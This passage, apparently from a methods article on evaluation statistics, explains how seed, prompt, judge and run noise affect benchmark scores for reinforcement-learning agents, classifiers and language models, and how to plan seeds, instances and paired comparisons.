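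The acquisition verdict needs so many seeds because it is mostly noise. During training, the agent played 32 validation maps at regular intervals, and it counted as having acquired the task if it succeeded on at least 75% of them in two consecutive checks. For an agent with memory, randomness in its actions alone gives each check a standard error of about 5 percentage points. An agent whose true success rate is close to 75% can therefore pass or fail by luck, and the verdict doesn't record how close it came. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents, the verdict changed for eight of the 30 agents with memory.

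By this analysis, evaluation noise accounts for 76% of the variance in the verdict and 25% of the variance in the gap in final success. Evaluating each saved agent three times would therefore halve the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap in the verdict, from 93 to 46, but would reduce the number for final success only from 11 to 9. The 76% is a rough estimate, because the data are also consistent with no real differences in the verdict between seeds.

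A gap can be measured precisely and still be attributed to the wrong cause. The reward in this task shrinks with time, and an agent with memory can count its steps. Reveron-Fonseca gave the time as an extra input to a memory-free network of the same size, which then scored within 3.3 points of the agents with memory on 64 new maps (95% interval for those maps: 0.9 to 6.0). The extra input alone raised the network's success by 26.6 points, so most of the advantage of the agents with memory came from knowing the time.

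### Seeds that are lucky on only one test set

Networks trained from different seeds can differ in test accuracy without differing in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.149 percentage points. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring seeds were 1.4 points apart, a gap large enough to look like a real improvement.

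Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that scored highest on one half averaged only 0.02 points higher than the other networks on the other half. A developer who trained many networks and kept the one with the highest test score would gain almost nothing on new images.

In the crossed model, these networks have a seed × image component but almost no seed component. A finished classifier gives the same answer whenever it sees the same image, so there is no noise term, and the variance between seeds on a fixed test set of n images is

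σ_seed² + σ_seed×image²/n

Jordan derives an equivalent formula and uses it to estimate σ_seed². The method adds up the variance between seeds on each image, divides by n², and subtracts the result from the variance of the overall accuracy. These two quantities would be equal if errors on different images were unrelated. Their square roots are 0.145 and 0.149 points. The difference between the two variances, multiplied by n/(n − 1), gives σ_seed², which makes σ_seed about 0.033 points. Only about a twentieth of the observed variance between seeds would therefore remain with an unlimited supply of new images. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.118 points on the test set and 0.034 on the underlying population.

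For these classifiers, one training run is nearly enough to estimate how well the method does on new images. The standard error from one run is √(0.944 × 0.056/10,000), or 0.23 points. Averaging over unlimited training runs would remove the seed and seed × image terms but still leave a standard error of about 0.18 points from the choice of test images.

Jordan also shows how to predict the variation between seeds without repeating the training. For two-class problems, the variance of the test error between seeds is about error/(2n) if σ_seed² is negligible and the networks are well calibrated as a group. Calibration here means that if 30% of the trained networks put certain images in a class, about 30% of those images belong to it. An error rate of 10% on 1,000 examples would give a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The formula fitted 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10 almost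 perfectly.

The memory-free agents on the grid were quite different. The seed component accounted for 58% of the variance between their scores on 64 maps, so an agent that did well there would probably also do better than average elsewhere. Jordan found large seed components in some settings too:

| Setting | Standard deviation on the test set | On the underlying population |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full training | 0.149 | 0.033 |
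| CIFAR-10, 4 passes through the training data | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-Base, adapted to a sentence task | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, adapted to the same task | 2.24 | 2.08 |

BERT-Base and BERT-Large are two sizes of the same language model, so even closely related systems can differ greatly in this respect. The seed component also depends on the test population. The ImageNet networks had a σ_seed of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches, which differ from their training images. Even if the seed component was small in a similar experiment, a developer can't assume it will be small again, especially when the agent will face unfamiliar conditions.

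Training randomizes the starting network, the order of examples and the alterations to the images. In long training runs, varying only one of these produced about as much variation as varying all three, so fixing the other two does little to reduce it. Even multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 changed the final predictions nearly as much as a new seed did. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce, but the result still comes from one random draw.

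### Prompts and judges

Language-model evaluations have other shared draws. A tester often puts the same instructions before every question and has another language model, the judge, grade every answer. If the instructions happen to suit the model being tested, or the judge happens to be lenient, the score will be too high. Averaging over more questions does not reduce this error, though it would reduce the error from randomly rephrasing each question separately.

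With V wordings and J judges in a crossed design, the variance of the average includes

σ_prompt²/V + σ_judge²/J

Neither term depends on the number of questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows the effect with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three language-model judges replaced the voters and graded the answers using five wordings of the instructions. The average across judges and wordings served as the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording were reasonably accurate with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for that judge and wording.

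Judges were also the main source of uncertainty on AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often models give unsafe answers. Differences between the three judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, their disagreements about particular answers 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge 12.4%. Variation between repeated runs made up less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, but require nine times as many evaluations. Using eight repeats and two more wordings would reduce it by only another 5%, and require 120 times as many evaluations as the original setup.

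These designs have every judge grade every answer, but a tester can also divide the answers among several judges, which takes no more grading than using one judge. Suppose judges differ in their average pass rate by a standard deviation of 3 points, and all other sources contribute a variance of 0.24 to a single verdict. If one judge grades 1,000 answers, the standard error is 3.4 points, and grading 10,000 answers lowers it only to 3.0. If three judges each grade a random third of the 1,000 answers, the standard error is 2.3 points, and with nine judges it is 1.8. To compare two models this way, the tester should have the same judge grade both models' answers to each question.

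Shared draws don't always matter this much. Messing found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key rather than by judges, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for only 2.7%. The best use of the budget was to ask more questions and, once those ran out, to vary the wording. Asking each question three times in the same words gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from this plan.

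The influence of a prompt can also depend on what the tester measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each combination. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% in how many there were. Variation between runs accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively. Some of the prompts gave the model a creative persona or told it to reason in steps, so the 36% is probably higher than it would be for simple rewordings. Because the experiment used only one object, it also can't show how much the results would vary between tasks.

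For agents, the harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) is another shared draw. The error bars on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard reflect only repeated runs on the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring scores. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and from how well each model works with each harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Someone who will use the model with only one harness can treat that harness as fixed and leave out its variation.

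Judges can be fixed or random in the same way. Differences between judges count as error if the score is supposed to show what any competent judge would decide, but not if the benchmark defines its score as the verdict of three named judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data in which three models grade 120 short texts under four prompt wordings. Whether the judges are treated as fixed or random changes the estimated reliability of the same grades, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between texts, from 0.93 to 0.98.

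Five runs of one simulated model with one wording had an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model's reliability across models and wordings was 0.74. Averaging five of its runs raised this to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

With so few judges, the tester can't estimate the differences between them precisely. In Kishore's simulation, the 95% interval for the variance in severity between the three models runs from 0.02 to 4.14. Kishore also gave all the simulated judges a preference for longer texts, and their grades still agreed well with one another and with those of simulated human raters. Averaging over more judges with the same preference would not remove this bias.

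## How large seed variance is in deep reinforcement learning and machine learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. To test a new training method, researchers usually train separate agents on each task in a standard list, using several seeds per task, and average the final scores. A run means training an agent and then testing it. Because every task has its own agents, a lucky training run raises the score on only one task, so differences between training runs on the same task count as within-instance variance. The average over a fixed list of M tasks then has variance σ_W²/(Mr), as for any benchmark where every instance is used. Reveron-Fonseca's agents, by contrast, each played all 64 maps, so the luck of one training run affected 64 scores.

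Most of this work aims to estimate a method's expected score over training seeds on the listed tasks. The lists are short, sometimes only one task, and a single run can take days of computing.

### Ten identical runs

Warnings about seeds in deep reinforcement learning date from 2017, when researchers commonly averaged five runs or fewer. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) trained two simulated robots, the two-legged runner Half-Cheetah and the one-legged Hopper, ten times each with the same method, TRPO, changing only the seed. They then randomly split each robot's ten runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The two curves were clearly apart for Half-Cheetah (p = 0.0016 in a t-test), but the difference was not significant for Hopper (p = 0.18).

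*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) also reports the Half-Cheetah result. Both papers give a t-statistic of −9.0916, so they describe one experiment, not two independent ones.

The p-value probably overstates how strange the result was. Even splitting ten draws from a bell curve into the five highest and the five lowest typically gives a t-statistic of only 4 or 5. The reported value averages t-tests over the whole of training, and it isn't clear what was used as an observation in those tests. Elsewhere in the paper, Islam and colleagues run t-tests on individual episodes. If they did so here, they treated many episodes from the same five agents as independent, which is pseudoreplication. The plotted curves still show that the average of five runs can be far from the average of another five.

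Variation between runs depends heavily on the task and the method. Henderson and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from five runs. For DDPG on Half-Cheetah, the average score was 5,037 and the interval ran from 3,664 to 6,574, or about 29% either side of the average. For TRPO on Hopper, the interval was only about 4% either side.

They also found differences between implementations of the same algorithm. Three published implementations of TRPO, run with the same settings on Half-Cheetah, scored 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors between 140 and 317. If a researcher picks one implementation as the baseline, that choice affects every baseline run, so adding seeds would not average it out.

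### How many seeds a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran the same implementation of DDPG on Half-Cheetah in two groups of five seeds and found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.031). A test at the 5% level should produce such a false positive in one comparison out of 20. To measure the actual rate, they took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two groups from them at random. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test (which allows the two algorithms to have different variances) gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test about 10%.

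So a t-test that counts each seed as one observation is roughly honest even with five seeds. The greater danger with so few is missing a real difference. Colas and colleagues work through an example with two variants of DDPG. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, a difference of 1,382, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. With N seeds per variant, the standard error of the difference is

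√((1,341² + 990²)/N)

For N = 5 this is 745, so a true difference of 1,382 would be 1.85 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 1.88, and would therefore miss the difference about half of the time. A two-sided test, which allows for either variant being better, needs 2.34 and misses it more often:

| Seeds per variant | Standard error | Missed by one-sided test | Missed by two-sided test |
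|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 745 | 51% | 64% |
| 10 | 527 | 19% | 31% |
| 13 | 462 | 11% | 19% |
| 20 | 373 | 2% | 5% |

Colas and colleagues use a one-sided test and choose ten seeds, which gives a miss rate just under 20%. A two-sided test would need 13 seeds to keep the miss rate under 20%.

Both inputs to this calculation are unreliable when estimated from five runs. When Colas and colleagues ran ten seeds of each variant, the standard deviations were 1,086 and 1,454, and the variant that had seemed noisier now had the smaller one. They show that a large but realistic underestimate of the standard deviations could lead a researcher to plan for seven seeds when the experiment needs 17. They therefore recommend a pilot of at least 20 seeds, followed by more runs than the formula gives.

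The difference of 1,382 is no more reliable, since its standard error is 745. If the true difference were half as large, the two-sided test would need nearly 50 seeds per variant. A researcher should plan for the smallest difference that would matter rather than the one observed in the pilot. In this case, the difference persisted with ten seeds, at 1,633 (p = 0.0037).

### Variation within one trained agent

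A trained agent's score also varies from one game to the next. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents on five Atari video games with three methods and ten seeds each, then had every agent play 100 games. Many agents scored very unevenly across those games. In Breakout, scores covered almost the whole range possible in the first level. In Q*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with A2C had two peaks, and their average of 2,425 fell between the peaks, where few scores lay. In Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only in the agents' pooled scores, because some seeds had produced better agents than others.

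Clary and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the whole distribution, and that even a mean with a standard error is inappropriate when the distribution has two peaks. That is good advice for anyone who wants to know what a typical game looks like, but if the target is the expected score, the mean is the right summary whatever the distribution's shape.

For Breakout, Clary and colleagues report a mean of 209.3 ± 3.2. If the 3.2 was computed from all 1,000 games, it is the right standard error for these ten agents but not for the training method. The standard error for the training method has to be computed from the spread of the ten agents' averages.

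Playing another game takes far less compute than training another agent, so the formula for the best number of runs per instance applies again, with trained agents in place of instances. Suppose training an agent takes as much compute as playing 1,000 games, and the standard deviation between agents is a third of the standard deviation between games. The best number of games per agent is then √(1,000 × 9), or about 95. Playing only five or ten games per agent wastes compute, because reaching the same precision then requires training more agents.

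### Few runs on many games

Five runs on one task give a poor estimate, but with five runs on each of 50 tasks, much of the random variation cancels in the average over all 250 runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined whether enough of it cancels on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent learns from only two or three hours of play. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues made 100 runs per game for each algorithm they studied, which took a total of 2,400 to 3,600 days of processor time. They then drew small sets of runs from these to see how much the published numbers could have varied.

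Scores in this field are "human-normalised", so random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Some scores are so high that a single game can strongly affect a plain mean over games. On a longer benchmark with 55 Atari games, two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, almost as much as playing every game at human level.

Many researchers therefore reported the median, which is the score on the middle game after averaging the runs on each. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median was very noisy. Even when one algorithm's scores were 25% higher than another's, it took 25 runs per game to detect the difference reliably, and a 10% advantage took 100. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the value with 100 by 0.03, which is over a third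 of SPR's average lead over a rival.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean instead of the median. To compute it, the tester pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the tester discards 65 scores at each end and averages the middle 130. The interquartile mean varies much less than the median, and its bias with few runs is small. With three runs of SPR, the bias is 0.006, compared with 0.05 for the median.

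The interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, estimates a different quantity from the ordinary mean. Because games differ greatly in difficulty, the discarded scores come mostly from the games where the algorithm does best and worst, so those games have little effect on the result. It is also a poor choice for pass/fail scores. If 60% of runs succeed, 35 of every 50 remaining runs are successes, so the interquartile mean is 0.7. If more than 75% succeed, it is always 1.

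Agarwal and colleagues show the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. They resample each game's runs with replacement, keeping the number of runs per game the same, and calculate the interquartile mean of the combined sample. They repeat this 50,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of these means. The intervals were accurate with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Accurate intervals for the mean of a single game took 20 to 30 runs or more, because a handful of results from one game is too little to resample from.

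Every resample contains the same 26 games, so these intervals exclude uncertainty from the choice of games. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues also resample the games in the 55-game benchmark, which makes the intervals much wider. The wider interval is needed to claim that one algorithm learns better than another in general, but the narrower one is enough to decide whether a reported improvement on the benchmark is real.

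Many improvements did not clearly pass this easier test. On six robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were meant to improve on. On Atari 100k, OTR had a higher published median than DER, but DER seemed better when each was run 100 times per game.

Results can vary even when the seed is fixed. Agarwal and colleagues ran DER 100 times on each game, then repeated the runs with the same 100 seeds. The two sets of results were only weakly correlated, because graphics processors add randomness that the seeds don't control.

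### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the seed usually matters less than the choice of data. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of random variation on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, two language tasks, and predicting how protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they trained the model 200 times, varying only that source.

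Redrawing the training and test examples caused the most variation. The random starting weights and the order of the training examples each generally caused less than half as much variance. On the three classification tasks, the variation from redrawing the data was close to what the number of test examples alone would predict, so a larger test set would have removed much of it. Jordan's image classifiers fit this pattern, since their variance between seeds was about two fifths of the variance expected from a test set of 10,000 images.

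Tuning also adds variance, because the search for good settings involves random or arbitrary choices. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the whole search 20 times with each of three common methods, trying 200 settings each time. On average, the final scores varied as much between searches as between sets of starting weights. Most researchers search once and reuse the result in every later run, so averaging over those runs does not reduce the variance from the search.

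Runs that share the same settings form a group, so the design effect applies to them. If the correlation between them is ρ, averaging even an unlimited number is only as precise as averaging 1/ρ independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found that when only the starting weights changed between runs, the usual practice, 100 runs were equivalent to at most about two fully independent ones. When everything except the tuned settings changed, they were equivalent to between two and 100, depending on the task.

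With a single tuning search, changing everything else between runs took no more computing time than changing only the starting weights. One hundred runs took 21 hours this way, compared with 1,070 hours with a fresh search for each run. A researcher with time for only one search should therefore still redraw the data split, the starting weights and the order of examples for every run. The individual scores will vary more, but their average will be closer to the true performance.

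### Runs that succeed or fail

By 2026, faster simulators had made it practical to run many seeds on some tasks. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark in which simulated robots must earn rewards without breaking safety limits. The simulation runs entirely on a graphics processor, at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of an older benchmark. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated how wide the 95% interval would have been with fewer seeds. On average, the interval was ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

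They conclude that seeds beyond the fifth bring little on most tasks. But the standard error keeps falling after that, and 20 seeds halve it compared with five. Between two seeds and five, the interval shrank by a factor of four, whereas the true standard error falls by a factor of only 1.6. Much of the extra narrowing probably comes from the allowance an interval makes for a poorly known standard deviation. The usual t-interval, for example, multiplies the standard error by 12.7 with two seeds and by 2.8 with five, and the multiplier hardly changes after that.

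The average also hides large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on the two easiest tasks and about 30% on three others. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because training sometimes fails completely. Suppose 30% of training runs score zero and the rest all reach the same good score. The standard deviation is then 65% of the mean, and a 95% interval from 20 seeds extends about 31% of the mean on either side.

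All-or-nothing outcomes also make estimates from small samples look more certain than they are. On two of the eight tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found a narrower interval with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. If a method succeeds in 80% of training runs, three runs will all succeed about half the time. The estimated standard deviation is then close to zero, and the results show no sign that one run in five fails.

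Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had the opposite luck in *RLDiscover*, where their best program scored worse over three seeds than over ten. Their system uses a language model to rewrite the code of training methods and keeps the versions that score best. One test task was MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. An agent that learns to do this scores about −130, and one that doesn't scores exactly −200. The best program averaged −178.6 over three seeds, because two of the runs failed, and −144.9 over ten seeds, with eight successes. A program with an 80% success rate will fail at least twice in three runs about 10% of the time, so the three-seed result was unlucky but not extraordinary.

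Ten seeds were enough to show a real improvement, since the original method failed on all ten, but too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

Li and colleagues used only three seeds on other tasks with equally erratic outcomes. On a robot-arm pick-and-place task, the evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. They report an improvement by a factor of 141, from an average of 6.8 for the original method to 964.7. That improvement depends on a single successful run, and a t-interval for the average would extend from below zero to about 5,100. Reporting one success in three runs would describe the result better than the average does.

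The choice of training settings can also change a score this much. On a block-pushing task in CRAX, three methods scored between 25 and 34. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting, a limit on how far each update can change the agent, all three rose to about 81 and overtook the method that had been ahead. Running more seeds at the original setting would have increased confidence in the wrong ranking.

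### Reporting only the best seeds

When runs vary this much, a researcher can gain a lot by leaving out the bad ones. Henderson and colleagues point to papers that selected the top few runs from a larger number, and Islam and colleagues found that a widely used code library included a routine for searching for the best seed. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected gain in standard deviations between runs is:

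| Runs reported | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Best 5 of 10 | 0.74 |
| Best 3 of 10 | 1.07 |
| Best 1 of 5 | 1.16 |
| Best 1 of 10 | 1.54 |

Averaging the best five of ten runs would add about 990 points to the estimate for the noisier of the two DDPG variants, which has a standard deviation of 1,341. That is over two thirds of the difference that Colas and colleagues were trying to detect. The selected runs would also be closer together than a random five, so the error bar would shrink even though the estimate was more biased. Making more runs doesn't reduce this bias, because the best of 100 is further above the average than the best of ten.

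Reported scores can also include a maximum that is harder to notice. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published scores for one Atari algorithm, CURL, were the highest of ten evaluations made during training, instead of the usual score at the end. When they scored the older algorithm DER the same way, its results were far above CURL's published ones. Another algorithm, SUNRISE, had used the best of eight settings for each game. When they applied the same selection to DER, using a dummy setting that had no effect, they reproduced much of the supposed improvement.

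Some users can train ten agents and keep the best one. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this is a different algorithm, in which a single run consists of training ten agents and choosing one. It is legitimate to estimate this algorithm's expected score, but doing so takes several sets of ten training runs. The chosen agent also needs a new evaluation, because it looked best partly through luck in the first one.

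Choosing between programs has the same effect as choosing between seeds. Li and colleagues selected each winner from many candidates, so they retrained the winners for their final comparison. Of nine winners with recorded selection scores, seven scored lower after retraining and two scored higher. The drops were small, at most 0.071 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score.

### Where to add training runs

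New tasks still improve an estimate of the population mean more than new seeds do. But a new robot task needs a simulated body, a reward function and a lot of testing, and comparisons with published results require the standard list of tasks. When each task needs its own training and the list is short and fixed, extra runs can only go to more seeds.

Extra seeds help most on noisy tasks. Suppose a benchmark has eight tasks scored from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation between runs of 5 points on four of them and 30 points on the other four. Ten seeds on every task take 80 runs and give the average a standard error of 2.4 points. Three seeds on each steady task and 17 on each noisy one also take 80 runs, but lower the standard error to 2.0 points. Reaching 2.0 points with the same number of seeds on every task would take about 15 seeds per task, or 120 runs.

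The researcher has to know which tasks are noisy, and three runs with similar results are poor evidence that a task varies little between seeds. Results from earlier methods on the same tasks are a safer guide. Without them, it is better to start with the same number of seeds on each task and add more based only on the variation between runs, with the same number added for every method compared. Adding seeds only where a favoured method has done badly would bias the result in its favour.

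## Comparing two systems on the same instances

Testers often want to know which of two systems is better, and by how much. A company may be choosing between two coding agents, or a researcher may want to know whether a change to a solver helped. The quantity to estimate is then the difference between the two systems' expected scores, averaged over a class of instances or a fixed benchmark. When both systems attempt the same instances, an unusually easy set raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels most of that effect. Randomness between runs doesn't cancel in this way, so repeated runs are more useful for comparing two systems than for estimating a single score.

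### The variance of a paired difference

Write D_i = μ_Ai − μ_Bi for the difference between the two systems' expected scores on instance i, and ω² for the variance of D_i across instances. If the tester runs each system r times on each of n random instances, the estimated difference has variance

ω²/n + (σ_WA² + σ_WB²)/(nr)

This has the same form as the variance of a single score. The between-instance part, as Miller writes it, is

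ω² = σ_BA² + σ_BB² − 2Cov(μ_Ai, μ_Bi)

The covariance is large when the same instances are hard for both systems. If each system had its own random sample of instances, the covariance would be zero and the between-instance part of the variance would be σ_BA² + σ_BB². Run noise is independent between the two systems, so its variances add rather than cancel when one system's score is subtracted from the other's.

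Let agent A be the familiar one, which fixes easy bugs with probability 0.9 and hard bugs with probability 0.3. Agent B has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, so its mean is 0.55 and A is better by 0.05. The difference is 0.2 on easy bugs and −0.1 on hard ones, which gives ω² = 0.15² = 0.0225. The within-instance variances are 0.15 for A and 0.225 for B, or 0.375 in total. With 100 bugs per agent, the standard error of the difference is:

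| Runs per bug | Different bugs for each agent | Same bugs for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| No limit | 0.034 | 0.015 |

Using the same bugs for both systems lowers the standard error by only 10% with one run per bug, because run noise then makes up most of the variance, but by 37% with ten runs per bug.

The tester estimates the standard error by subtracting the two scores on each instance and dividing the standard deviation of these differences by √n. For pass/fail scores with one run each, only the disagreements matter, meaning the instances that one system passes and the other fails. Suppose that on 200 bugs, A alone fixes 45 and B alone fixes 35. The difference is 10/200 = 0.05 and its standard error is about √(45 + 35)/200 = 0.045, so this is weak evidence that A is better. Wang shows that the bootstrap and the sign test give practically the same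 answer. The sign test gives the probability that coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 35. A reader who has only the two published scores can't do this calculation, because many different numbers of disagreements fit the same two scores.

### How the best split changes

With an unlimited supply of bugs and N runs per agent, r on each bug, the variance of the difference is (rω² + σ_WA² + σ_WB²)/N. One run per bug still gives the lowest variance, but repeated runs reduce precision less than they do when estimating one agent's score. Going from 100 bugs with one run each to 20 bugs with five runs each raises the standard error of A's score from 0.049 to 0.077, but raises the standard error of the difference between A and B only from 0.063 to 0.070.

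When new instances are expensive, the best number of runs is therefore higher for a comparison. Each repeat now involves a run of both systems, so the formula becomes

r* = √(c_I(σ_WA² + σ_WB²) / (2c_R ω²))

If preparing a bug costs as much as 15 runs, the company should run each agent 11 times per bug, rather than the five times that were best for estimating A's score alone.

To detect the true difference of 5 points 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, the company needs about 1,250 bugs if each agent runs once per bug, or about 190 bugs if each runs ten times. The second plan takes about 1,900 runs per agent instead of 1,250, but a company with only 200 bugs on file could use it. With fewer than about 70 bugs, no number of repeats would be enough.

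When all M instances of a benchmark are used, the variance of the estimated difference is ω²/M + (σ_WA² + σ_WB²)/(Mr). Running ten passes instead of one reduces this variance by 85%, while the variance of A's score, as an estimate of its population mean, falls by 56%. If the target is the difference on these M instances only, the ω² term drops out, and more passes can make the estimate as precise as desired. Bjarnason and colleagues use this target when they calculate how many passes it takes to detect an improvement.

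In Miller's example, both models' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then halves the between-question variance, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller gives 1/9, an arithmetic slip that makes his later figures slightly pessimistic. With the correct value, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 12.9 points to 6.8 when each question is asked ten times instead of once. Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5. Without run noise, detecting a difference of 3 points would take 727 questions rather than Miller's 969.

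### Measurements on 100,000 pairs of models

How much repeated runs help depends on how ω² compares with run noise. Wang (December 2025, since revised) measured both on more than 100,000 pairs of language models across many benchmarks. The run noise in a paired difference was typically larger than the question noise. On MATH500, the question part of the standard error was usually less than half the run part. Wang's explanation is that current models learn from similar data by similar methods, so models of similar overall ability tend to succeed on the same questions.

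HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows what this means for a comparison. For two typical models with an accuracy of about 50%, Wang gives these figures in percentage points:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

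Pairing alone and averaging alone bring the same gain here because about half of each model's variance lies between questions, which pairing mostly removes, and about half lies between runs, which averaging mostly removes. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would be significant. A true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only half of the time, and one about 1.4 times as large would reach it 80% of the time.

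Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who see only the scores. With one run per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about equal to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). If two agents each solve about 70% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 2.0 points, so a lead of less than 4 points would not be significant. The rule fails for multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing, because two models' random guesses agree too rarely for the rule to hold.

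The most extreme case came from two models, A and B, trained from the same checkpoint. The researchers tested them repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified during training, and B's score stayed above A's. The difference was not meaningful in an unpaired analysis. In a paired analysis, B's lead was 1.7 standard errors with one run per task and 3.5 after averaging each task over five successive checkpoints. The standard error from question noise was only about a sixth of that from run noise. At that ratio, averaging 36 runs per task would make the two standard errors equal and cut the total to about a quarter.

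Training curves like these use the same 500 tasks throughout, so their scatter reflects run noise but not question noise. They were a reasonable guide here because question noise was so small. Even so, a lead of 3.5 standard errors is evidence about these two training runs, not about the methods behind them. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On NQ, a question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance alone would produce. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, fewer did.

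Run noise doesn't always dominate, as Wang's CRUXEval results at a low temperature showed. All the measurements come from tests where each answer is scored as right or wrong, and tests with other kinds of scores may behave differently.

Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments but warns that it can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 true-or-false questions and model B has a 61% chance. With one run per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, too large to distinguish the two models. With enough runs, B's lead becomes significant, but so would a lead of a hundredth of a point, so the tester has to decide separately how large a difference matters.

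A better average may also have no value to someone who combines several answers to each question. If A is right 60% of the time on every question and B 90% of the time, taking the most common of many answers brings both close to 100%. Averaging more runs makes the estimate of expected accuracy more precise, but expected accuracy is the right quantity to compare only if users will take one answer per question.

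### Campelo and Wanner's method

Campelo and Wanner developed a method for planning comparisons of heuristic solvers. In their method, the number of instances determines how likely the experiment is to detect a difference across the whole class of instances, and the number of runs per instance determines how accurately it measures the difference on each one.

To choose the number of instances, the tester picks the smallest difference that would matter in practice and divides it by the standard deviation of the paired differences across instances. If the ratio is 0.5, a paired t-test needs 34 instances to detect the difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. The test uses one number per instance, the difference between the two systems' averages, so the effective sample size is 34 whether each system runs once or 50 times on each instance. Repeated runs can still reduce the number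 of instances needed, because they lower the standard deviation of the differences. For the two coding agents, it falls from 0.63 with one run per bug to 0.24 with ten.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Five systems require ten comparisons, and if the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Campelo and Wanner therefore use a stricter significance level, which requires more instances. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of instances needed from 34 to 58. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach, a single analysis of variance for all the models, which is equivalent to the paired t-test when there are only two. Campelo and Wanner regard such an overall test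 as optional, because a significant result shows only that some systems differ, not which ones.

To choose the number of runs on each instance, they extend the rule of Campelo and Takahashi that each system's runs should be in proportion to its standard deviation. The rule follows from the standard error of the difference on that instance:

√(σ_A²/r_A + σ_B²/r_B)

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations between runs on that instance. Moving a run from B to A lowers the first term by about σ_A²/r_A² and raises the second by about σ_B²/r_B². The best split makes these equal, so

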